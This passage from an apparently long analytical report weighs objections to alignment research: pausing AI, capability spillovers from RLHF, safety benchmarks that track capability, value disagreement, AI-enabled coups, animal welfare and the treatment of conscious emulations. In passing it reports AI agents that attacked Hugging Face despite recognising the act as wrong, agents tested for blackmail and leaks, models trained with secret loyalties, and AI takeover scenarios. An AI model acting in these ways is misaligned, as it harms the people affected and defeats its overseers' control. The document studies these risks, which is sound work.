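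Amodei's plan, which would let training continue, starts by placing outside evaluators in each company, a step Anthropic has accepted. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination would otherwise be legally difficult. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over AI research completely. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

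His change of mind is reasonable given his premises. If time is valuable only when researchers have something to study, it was less valuable in 2023 than it is now. The change also fits Ord's point about nearsightedness. But it was convenient for a company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and was among the leaders by 2026, and his reasoning leaves out uses of time that don't require an advanced model, such as writing laws, training researchers and working on theory.

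Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks Amodei asserts his most important point without arguing for it, namely that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts this for most problems with today's systems but doubts it for superintelligence. If he is right, an extra year or two may not be nearly enough, and a company that races to set a good example is mostly adding to the race.

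Many AI researchers want at least the option of slowing down. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity does not commit anyone to using it, so even people who would not slow down today can support it.

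### Objections to slowing down

Amodei's old objection still applies. Alignment researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones, so a long freeze would leave them studying less and less relevant systems. Bostrom assumes the same when he expects safety research to progress fastest once general AI exists. The objection is a strong argument against a long freeze at a low level of capability, like the one critics feared in 2023. It is weaker against a slowdown in 2026, when researchers still have plenty of misbehaviour to explain, such as the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

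A freeze could also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends, because chips and algorithms may keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models. People would then have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt the military, so that secret programmes replace public ones. Enforcing the rules might require a system of control that stays in place after it is no longer needed. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept another one later, when it would do more good. Steady pacing avoids the sudden jump but still requires enforcement.

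A company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful one, and Amodei fears the same between countries, with authoritarian states building powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with the leader. If so, the leader can spend several months on extra safety work without anyone's agreement, but the second year of Amodei's "year or two" would need China's cooperation or stricter limits on the chips it can buy. Amodei wants both. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks cooperation is less far-fetched than most people assume, because he expects both governments to see the danger as systems improve, provided that progress is gradual. That condition matters because Amodei is worried about sudden progress.

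Sick people have the most direct objection to slowing AI development. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a one-year slowdown delayed this by a full year, about 31 million more people would die. To save as many lives in expectation, the slowdown would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points.

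The harm from a delay is probably smaller. Clinical trials and the slow spread of new medicines also hold up cures, so delaying the most advanced models by a year need not delay every cure by a year. Companies can also keep using existing models for medical research while they hold back new ones.

People who put the risk from AI at 10% will find it easy to believe that a year of good research could cut it by 0.4 percentage points, since that is only a twenty-fifth of the risk. For people who put it at 1%, as Belrose and Pope roughly do, the same cut would be two-fifths of the risk, which is a lot to expect from a year of research. They have good reason to oppose a slowdown that would make patients wait longer for treatments, but much less reason to oppose a bigger alignment budget, because a donor can hire another ten researchers without delaying anyone's treatment.

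## The objection that alignment research makes AI more dangerous

Hiring more alignment researchers could bring a disaster closer. Some alignment methods also make models more capable or easier to sell, and some work labeled "safety" may really be capability research. A method that works for a while may also encourage companies to deploy more powerful systems, which would do more harm when they eventually fail. If these effects are large enough, premise 4 is false, because the research raises the risk it was supposed to lower.

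### Human feedback and the chatbot boom

A capability spillover is a gain in AI capability that results from alignment research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Before such training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it sees, so it may respond to a request for a soup recipe with more requests for recipes.

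Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to study what happens when people can no longer judge a model's work, and thought researchers had to get the simple version running first. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

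Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, disagreed. He thought companies could have made a chatbot nearly as good by training it on examples of good answers, and would soon have come up with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) anyway. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it let the public see how good language models already were. He guessed that his own work had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

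The AI safety company Conjecture mistakenly argued in its reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), that small early gains in capability matter a great deal because progress is exponential. Suppose capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous in ten years, at 1,024 times today's level. A method that raises capability by 6% today makes the danger arrive about a month early. The gap in capability keeps growing, but the lost time stays at one month. The same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. A method brings the danger forward by more than that only if it also brings in something else, such as investors, which is why Habryka's argument about ChatGPT is better than Conjecture's.

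Conjecture's argument about the burden of proof is more convincing. Capability research brings money and prestige, so people will find reasons to do it. Any group can also speed up AI without the others' agreement, so if nine out of ten groups decide a project is too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead.

Christiano also argued that some of the lost time comes back. If researchers leave an easy improvement undiscovered, people underestimate what AI can do, and progress jumps when somebody finds it. He later gave an example in which a method speeds up progress by a year now but brings dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because other things, such as better chips, still take time. If a year just before those systems arrive is twice as useful for safety as a year now, the method breaks even. Conjecture replied that nobody can bring out a model's hidden capabilities without discovering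 new ones, and that nobody knows which of them are safe.

Christiano agreed that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how large the harm is, which neither has measured.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues more broadly that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time to powerful AI. Companies quickly adopt any better way of making a system do what they want, both in their products and in tools for their own engineers. Even interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build faster. Critch doesn't conclude that all this work is harmful, because he thinks reaching powerful AI sooner is sometimes safer.

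His claim is most plausible for methods that make a product better, and companies will pay for many of those anyway. It is less plausible for a proof about debate or a test for hidden aims. A donor who funds only what companies neglect will therefore avoid some of the worst spillovers.

### Safety scores that measure capability

"Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how easily this could happen. They gave 26 chat models a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on common safety tests.

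A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 0.68. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour here.

| Subject of the safety test | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Recognising right and wrong | ETHICS | 0.82 |
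| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Questions for experiments on overseeing AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress in safety. The tests that correlated with capability often measured a model's knowledge, while several of the others measured its behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have done well on the ETHICS test, since they recognised that the attack was wrong.

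Ren and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. But a high correlation between benchmark scores and general capability doesn't prove that a line of research is worthless. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test used in experiments on oversight. Better readers naturally score higher on it, but their scores don't show whether the oversight methods work. The study also compared different models with one another, so its results don't rule out a method that makes a particular model more truthful without making it more capable.

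In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found that scores on several kinds of safety test correlated more closely with capability than with one another. One bias test describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be sexist, or it may be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on this test is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, yet it correlates better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

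However, more capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests also measured something distinct from capability, though the models that did well on them tended to refuse too many harmless requests.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 working as agents. Models with more knowledge were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers nearly doubled the number of models, so it may not mean much. More encouragingly for alignment research, models with similar knowledge but different developers differed in safety. Something other than capability affected safety, though the study can't show that it was safety training.

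Some safety tests are bad. In one of the four that Wang and colleagues examined, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Before paying for higher safety scores, a donor should therefore ask what else would raise them. But nobody has shown that alignment research in general is really capability research, and about half of the tests in the original study provided no evidence that it is.

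### When a helpful project costs too much time

Researchers sometimes defend a project that advances both capability and alignment by arguing that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, thinks this is often the wrong comparison.

In his model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 consecutive years, so assigning more than four people to them wouldn't finish them any sooner.

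Suppose AGI is 26 years away, just enough time to finish the long pieces of research, which take 25 years. A proposed project would immediately complete all 900 person-years of the shorter work, which is 90% of the research, but would bring AGI forward by two years. AGI would then arrive after 24 years, with a year of the long pieces still to go. Without the project, 180 people could do the same 900 person-years of work in five years, 21 years before AGI arrived.

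Soares thinks the parts of alignment research that take the longest are mostly theory. Einstein couldn't have produced general relativity in a month by hiring a hundred people, and sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that learns the subject with better concepts. Observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people. Soares suspects that researchers who accept less time in exchange for alignment progress are mostly getting more of these observations, when the lack of theory is what limits the field.

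The conclusion depends heavily on his numbers. If the long pieces took ten years, the same project would be excellent. If AGI is five years away, a 25-year piece can't be finished in time unless AI systems can do it faster, and protecting it is no reason to turn down other work. The two years are decisive in his example only because the time needed nearly equals the time available.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long the research will take, so it makes more sense to think in probabilities. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 25 years from now, and the longest piece of research takes 10 years, the research has a 75% chance of finishing in time. Bringing AGI forward by two years lowers that to 65%, which is a large drop. Bringing it forward by five days, roughly what Christiano thinks his work did, lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

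Faster AI progress also leaves less time for work on current systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a model in which a company can deploy AI safely only if it knows how to handle systems at least as capable as the ones it has built. If progress is twice as fast, newer systems replace each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it.

### The climber who is bound to fall

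Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work could be harmful even if it never directly adds to capability. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. You shouldn't give her the chalk, because it can't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so she may die when she would otherwise have broken a few bones.

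Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect things to go.
3. If people provide safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

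On this argument, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist will reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage requires hardly any. They add that even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still doubt that alignment will save humanity, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones.

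These are reasons to think failure is likely, but the argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose that without safety measures, an early accident would kill 10,000 people and the world would give up on powerful AI. With them, there would be a 90% chance that nothing ever goes wrong and a 10% chance of an accident that kills a million people. The safety measures would then raise the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 100,000.

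That example works only because the early accident ends the climb. If the climber breaks an ankle at four feet, recovers and sets off again, refusing her the chalk only postpones the problem. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you save the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town. But if the village is all you can save, you obviously should save it, so it is a mistake to consider only the size of the first disaster.

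They reply that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. They also point out that, with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. But they admit they have no conclusive answer to someone who thinks a small failure won't stop the climbing and a big one will. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives that view some support. It was a very small failure, since it killed nobody, and the companies kept developing AI.

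The third premise is also false of some safety work. A forum post about the paper objects that the main safety measure many people want is a pause, which is like asking the climber to come down. Alignment research can provide a reason to pause if it reveals a serious fault. Cappelen and colleagues themselves allow for handles bolted to the rock, which help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. A monitor that shuts down a misbehaving agent might work the same way.

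A milder version of the argument, which doesn't assume that disaster is inevitable, is that better alignment methods may not make AI safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a future in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems on the market a few years later are as risky as before. This could happen if companies respond to the extra safety by building more powerful systems. Suppose a company will accept a 1% risk of disaster, which it reaches at capability level 10. A new alignment method halves the risk at every level, so the company goes on to level 20, where the risk is 1% again. If a disaster at level 20 would do more damage than one at level 10, the expected harm has increased.

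An alignment method that halves the risk of disaster will lead a company to move faster only if fear of disaster was holding it back. If the company was already going as fast as its money and chips allowed, it can't speed up, and the method does halve the risk. Today's companies seem to be somewhere in between. They race each other, but OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some training to work on safety, so solving those safety problems would remove one of the few things slowing them down. Governments could prevent this speedup by lowering the risk they allow as alignment methods improve.

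### What avoiding spillovers would cost

Researchers who avoided every project that might advance capability would give up a lot of useful work. In his exchange with Conjecture, Christiano estimated the harm from spillovers at roughly 1% to 10% of the value of safety research, and thought it was nearer 1%.

Suppose safety researchers make up 5% of all AI researchers, and each advances capability a tenth as much as a colleague who is trying to. Suppose also that speeding up capability by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. These spillovers into capability would then cancel 5% × 0.1 × 10, or 5%, of the value of the safety work. If avoiding them meant giving up 30% of research topics, that would do much more harm than the spillovers themselves. Christiano expected the loss to be at least twice as large as the loss from cutting all safety research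 by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

The third number is the hardest to defend. If a lost month does a hundred times as much harm, rather than ten times, spillovers cancel half the value. The figures are also averages, and one project like RLHF could do more for capability than hundreds of others combined.

Some areas of alignment research seem to contribute little to AI capabilities. Training a model to resist attacks on its safeguards, or to stop telling users what they want to hear, doesn't obviously help it design a better chip. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found are useful but inconclusive evidence, because a method that improves the score on a test unrelated to capability can still improve capability. Theoretical work might occasionally produce a large capabilities advance, but Soares is fairly relaxed about it because he thinks it is the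 kind of alignment research that most needs the time.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommended that researchers report how their work affects capability as well as safety. It suggested that the most cautious course was to avoid general gains in capability altogether. This would be hard to follow strictly, since an agent that understands the world better is more capable but also less likely to cause harm by accident.

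### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

Some safety researchers now want to advance certain capabilities on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest speeding up the skills that alignment research needs, so that people can hand the research over to AI systems while those systems are still fairly weak. AI systems are much worse at philosophy and other conceptual work, where no program can check the answer, than at tasks like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where copies of Claude had a score to raise and closed most of a performance gap. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, proposes making AI better at strategy in the hope that it could help bring about a pause, though he warns that this might backfire.

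Supporters of this approach think AI models can improve at a narrow skill without becoming more capable in other areas. For example, one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make models much better at Ainu without making them better at the things they already discuss in English. AI companies are also working so hard to automate their own research that outsiders can add little to it, but the companies pay less attention to philosophy.

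Critics reply that capability research is also short of good reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. Asking a model to "think step by step" helped lead to today's reasoning models, though it looked like a harmless way to get better answers. A model that is good at philosophy may still be too untrustworthy to put in charge of alignment. And if the work does speed up AI, people campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify one will have less time.

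The Ainu example makes the separation look a little too easy, because a language is easier to separate from general intelligence than the ability to think clearly about a confusing problem. But researchers could test the idea by training a small model on philosophy, checking whether it also gets better at AI research, and stopping if it does.

### When a project does net good

A project that reduces the time available for alignment research does net good if it raises the chance of solving alignment enough to make up for the lost time. In the earlier example, there is a 75% chance of having enough time. If alignment research has a 40% chance of success when there is enough time, the overall chance of success is 30%. The table shows how high the 40% would have to rise to make up for the time lost to a project.

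| Time the project costs | Chance of enough time | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 40% |
| 5 days | 74.9% | 40.04% |
| 1 month | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| 2 years | 65% | 46.2% |

An alignment project that makes advanced AI arrive five days sooner has to achieve very little to justify itself, but one that makes it arrive two years sooner has to raise the success rate by more than six percentage points. Few research teams could honestly promise that.

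This calculation should include only the gains and losses that a project causes. If the next generation of models would have been more truthful anyway, that improvement doesn't count in the project's favor. If a rival would have discovered the same capability six months later, the project did no more harm than bringing the discovery forward by about six months. If companies respond to better alignment by building something more dangerous, the research can succeed and still leave people worse off, so a donor has to consider who will use the results.

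Keeping alignment research secret can limit its spillover into capabilities, but it also keeps the safety benefit from everyone else. A sensible compromise is to publish tests, such as those for hidden aims, and withhold training methods that mainly make models more capable. If a method would be profitable and its safety benefit can't be separated from its capability gain, donors should usually leave it to companies to fund.

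## The objection that human values are the wrong target

An alignment method that adds nothing to AI capabilities can still serve a bad purpose. People hold conflicting and sometimes cruel values, and nearly everyone cares more about humans than about other creatures. An AI system that faithfully adopts human aims may therefore not be worth funding.

### People disagree about values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that the technical problem is separate enough from the choice of values to be solved first. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of maximising happiness. It may be harder to train a system this way to respect a right that no amount of benefit to others can override. The training method may therefore favour some moral theories before anyone has discussed which values to choose.

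Gabriel compares six things an AI system could follow:

| Target | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The system may take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
| Intentions | People can intend foolish or cruel things |
| Preferences that people's behaviour reveals | People act on addictions and mistakes, and those with few opportunities learn to want less |
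| Preferences people would have if they were rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | Stealing may be in someone's interest, and it is unclear whose interests count |
| Moral values | People disagree about them |

Learning from behaviour also has a technical problem, because many aims fit the same actions. Someone who walks to work may enjoy exercise, dislike buses or be short of money. Everyday behaviour gives little evidence, too, about what people would want in an emergency.

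Gabriel prefers moral principles because they can combine the other targets. For example, a system could do what its user asks unless that would harm someone else. But somebody has to choose the principles. Gabriel thinks that even discovering the true moral theory wouldn't settle which ones to use, because reasonable people would still reject it, and building a powerful technology around it would impose it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose the principles, and considers three.

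The first is to use principles that people already accept, though for different reasons. One person may support human rights because life is sacred and another because rights prevent suffering. But the most widely accepted rights, such as the right not to be attacked, give an AI system little guidance beyond respecting those rights. Rights to food or health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics that found agreement on principles such as fairness, but not on what they meant. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group.

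The second is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety and some human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off people first.

The third is to combine everyone's views by voting or something like it. Suppose three people rank what an AI system should protect:

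| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Privacy | Safety | Free speech |
| Ben | Safety | Free speech | Privacy |
| Chloe | Free speech | Privacy | Safety |

Suppose three people rank privacy, safety and free speech. Two of them put privacy above safety, two put safety above free speech, and two put free speech above privacy, so the majority's preferences are circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it compares two options only by how people rank those two, and it never lets one person decide everything.

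Real companies are far from using any of these procedures. They write their own policies and pay people to rate a model's answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that the raters have a great deal of unexamined freedom to decide which principle wins when two conflict, for example when the answer that would calm a patient is the less complete one. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a system trained this way is aligned with the rating procedure and not necessarily with justice. Some companies have tried asking the public. Anthropic experimented with a set of principles that members of the public wrote, and OpenAI funded 10 teams in 12 countries to test ways of consulting people, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that neither company has fully built the results into its models.

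In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise the popular aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". They think it gives too little guidance when several people's interests are involved and ignores the need to justify an AI system to everyone it affects. They would align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should have a say in AI companies' objectives, infrastructure and design choices, not only in the data that models learn from.

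A fair process can still produce bad rules. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that majorities have often supported discrimination. Gabriel would respond by limiting what any majority can choose, but that again raises the question of who sets the limits.

Alignment research is still useful when people disagree about values. People who disagree about free speech nearly all agree that AI shouldn't kill them, and Gabriel separates this minimal aim of avoiding terrible outcomes from the far more ambitious aim of finding the best values. A fair vote on an AI system's values is useless if the system ignores the result, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored values they already recognised. The disagreement is a good reason to spend some of the money on fair procedures for choosing values, and to distrust anyone who says that engineers can make that choice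 alone.

### A system that obeys a tyrant

Dictators need other people's help, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within days. Research from 2025 on AI-enabled coups examined what could happen once AI systems can replace the soldiers and officials that a dictator would otherwise need.

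"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three main dangers. A head of state could equip the army with AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that ministries and armies later use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers and design weapons. In all three cases, the plan works better if the AI reliably does what its controller wants.

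This is a serious objection to research that makes any system obey any owner, but it is much weaker against other alignment research. A test for hidden aims could also expose a secret loyalty, and a model that refuses illegal orders no matter who gives them would be of little use in a coup. Governments and companies can help by requiring several people to approve sensitive uses and giving more than one institution access to the best models.

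Badly aligned AI also gives the public little protection from tyrants. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons and communications, and can't easily let others supervise it without revealing the plot. If the AI has aims of its own, it may keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a tyrant who understood it, but not one who believed the AI was loyal.

Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5%, but in a fifth of the cases it prevents, a dictator takes over instead. The research then cuts the risk of an AI takeover by five percentage points and raises the risk of dictatorship by one. It does net good unless dictatorship is more than five times as bad as an AI takeover. Some people may think it is, because death at least ends a person's suffering, while an AI-run dictatorship could last indefinitely, as Greaves and MacAskill warn.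 But even people who think so have more reason to change which alignment research they fund than to stop funding it.

### Animals and the limits of human concern

Many people treat their dogs as members of the family and buy bacon from pigs that never went outside. An AI system that learned its values from these people might preserve this difference in treatment for as long as it operated. Gabriel notes that moral principles can include the welfare of animals, but AI companies may have little commercial reason to choose such principles, because many of their customers eat meat and animals aren't customers.

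Some effective altruists would therefore rather widen humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, than fund alignment. For the far future, they worry more about artificial minds than about farm animals, because raising animals is an inefficient way to make food and may die out. Future people might use vast numbers of conscious programs as workers or experimental subjects, and could easily overlook suffering in a program that has no face and runs a mine on an asteroid.

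The case depends on how good the future is likely to be. Say that a good future is worth 100 and a bad one, full of suffering, is worth −100. The table shows the gain from raising the chance of survival by one percentage point, and from turning one percentage point of bad futures into good ones when survival is nearly certain:

| Chance that a surviving civilisation is good | Gain from more survival | Gain from better values |
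|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2 |

A pessimist should give the change in values 20 times as much weight as the change in survival, and an optimist only about twice as much. If the chance that the future goes well is below 50%, survival should be expected to do more harm than good. A common reply is that survival keeps humanity's options open, so wiser people can decide later. But that helps only if later people are likely to decide well, which the pessimist doubts.

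A better reply is that alignment research is more cost-effective than trying to change human values. Researchers can test whether a training method changed a model's behaviour, but nobody knows how to make people centuries from now care about a mining program, though moral concern has widened before, for example with the abolition of slavery. The table also understates the value of alignment by treating it only as a way to survive. An AI that ignores what people want will probably not look after pigs either, and if people do come to care more about animals, they will need alignment methods to make AI care about them. The objection supports counting animals when choosing an AI's values, and perhaps spending some money on changing human attitudes, but it gives little reason to stop alignment research.

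### Whether unaligned AI would create as much value

A more radical objection starts from Greaves and MacAskill's point that an AI takeover might leave the galaxy full of AI workers. A total utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind which species enjoys it. If the workers were happy, alignment research would protect the people alive now, but beyond that it would mostly affect which happy beings exist.

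On the most common version of utilitarianism, this depends on whether the machines have experiences that feel good or bad to them. An AI that wants to make paperclips might feel satisfied each time it makes one, as a collector feels satisfied after buying yet another watch. If so, the oddness of the goal doesn't matter. If the machine feels nothing, a galaxy full of paperclips is worth nothing. (Some utilitarians care about satisfying preferences whether or not anyone feels anything, and for them the argument is easier to make.)

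People who take this view give two reasons to expect machines to have moral value. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so it may appear in any sufficiently complex mind. AI models also learn from human writing, so even a failed attempt at alignment may produce goals closer to human ones than to maximizing paperclips. They also argue that humans with obedient AI wouldn't necessarily fill the universe with happiness. Most people want comfort for themselves and their families, and few want to create as many happy beings as possible. They might choose between conscious and unconscious AI workers mainly on cost, and unaligned AI might do the same.

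Many experts think machines could be conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite a 2020 survey in which half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In another survey, 67% of consciousness scientists thought machines could be conscious and 12% disagreed. But Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, lists several disputes behind those numbers, including whether consciousness needs particular biological processes, and doubts that researchers will settle them soon. The example of the octopus does little to settle the question about biology, because octopuses and humans both have neurons.

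Conscious machines might also not be happy. Animals evolved to rely heavily on pain to survive, and machines that learned from penalties might suffer too. As for their goals, Christiano has argued that comparing AI systems to children is no more accurate than comparing them to corporations. The universe could end up controlled by something like an automated PepsiCo that pursues profit forever.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that unaligned machines would be conscious and, if they were, an even chance that their lives would be good or equally bad. Their civilisation would then have an expected value of zero. Human control would have an advantage if people cared about the machines' welfare, because they could study consciousness before building trillions of minds and stop if they found that the minds were miserable.

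The objection assumes that unaligned AI would be conscious, happy and numerous, and it relies on a moral theory that most people reject. It can greatly reduce the value that a total utilitarian puts on alignment, but it doesn't weaken the case based on protecting people alive today, all of whom might die in an AI takeover.

### When nearly right is worse than wrong

Gabriel warns that a proxy that is "almost" right can still lead to disaster. With human values, partial success might be the worst outcome. An AI that cares only about paperclips would have no reason to keep conscious beings around unless they helped it make paperclips. An AI that shares most human values would want to keep people alive and perhaps create many more, so any mistake about how to treat them would matter enormously. If it valued life but not happiness, it might refuse to let anyone die, however much they suffered.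 A flipped sign can make a chess program play to lose, and a similar error could make an AI that knows in detail what people enjoy try to deprive them of it.

Here is an invented example, in which an empty future is worth 0 and a fully aligned one is worth 100:

| Outcome | Chance without the research | Chance with the research |
|---|---|---|
| AI indifferent to people | 60% | 40% |
| Nearly aligned AI | 5% | 10% |
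| Aligned AI | 35% | 50% |

If near misses are as bad as success is good, the research raises the expected value of the future from 30 to 40. If they are ten times as bad, it lowers the expected value from −15 to −50. The research breaks even when a near miss is three times as bad as success is good. People who think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness could easily put the ratio above three.

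The argument is weakest on probabilities, because nobody knows whether better research makes near misses more likely, by turning wide misses into near ones, or less likely, by turning near misses into successes. It probably does both at different stages. An indifferent AI could also cause immense suffering, since it might use conscious programs as labour or torture them to threaten a rival that cares about them.

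Researchers can also look for designs that do less harm when they fail. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", systems that choose from a top tier of good plans instead of always choosing the best one. If one of 1,000 plans gets the highest score by exploiting a mistake in the objective, a system that always picks the top-scoring plan will choose it every time, while one that picks at random from the top 100 will choose it 1% of the time. Another precaution is to keep AI systems correctable and give them modest tasks, instead of having them make sweeping changes to the world based on an early attempt to specify human values. Anyone who fears near misses has a good reason to fund this work.

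### What alignment might do to the AI

Alignment could harm the AI systems that researchers are trying to align, as well as people, animals and hypothetical future minds. Bradley and Saad imagine that around 2080 a company called OpenMind uses scans of thousands of volunteers to build Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Emma is as intelligent as an ordinary adult, and the science of the time strongly suggests that she is conscious.

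OpenMind wants to know what Emma would do if she were free, so it repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped and watches whether she copies herself or tries to kill her enemies. If she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her afraid whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values survive. By the time OpenMind releases her, Emma and her copies have lived through more than 10 billion subjective years.

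Bradley and Saad find ten ways in which this could wrong Emma. OpenMind:

- creates her to be useful and not for her own sake;
- destroys many versions of her;
- makes her suffer;
- deceives her;
- brainwashes her;
- watches her thoughts without her consent;
- exploits her labour;
- keeps her confined;
- limits her abilities;
- denies her any say in the rules she lives under.

The company would also have to show that it wasn't harming her in some way nobody had thought of, perhaps through a kind of suffering that humans can't experience.

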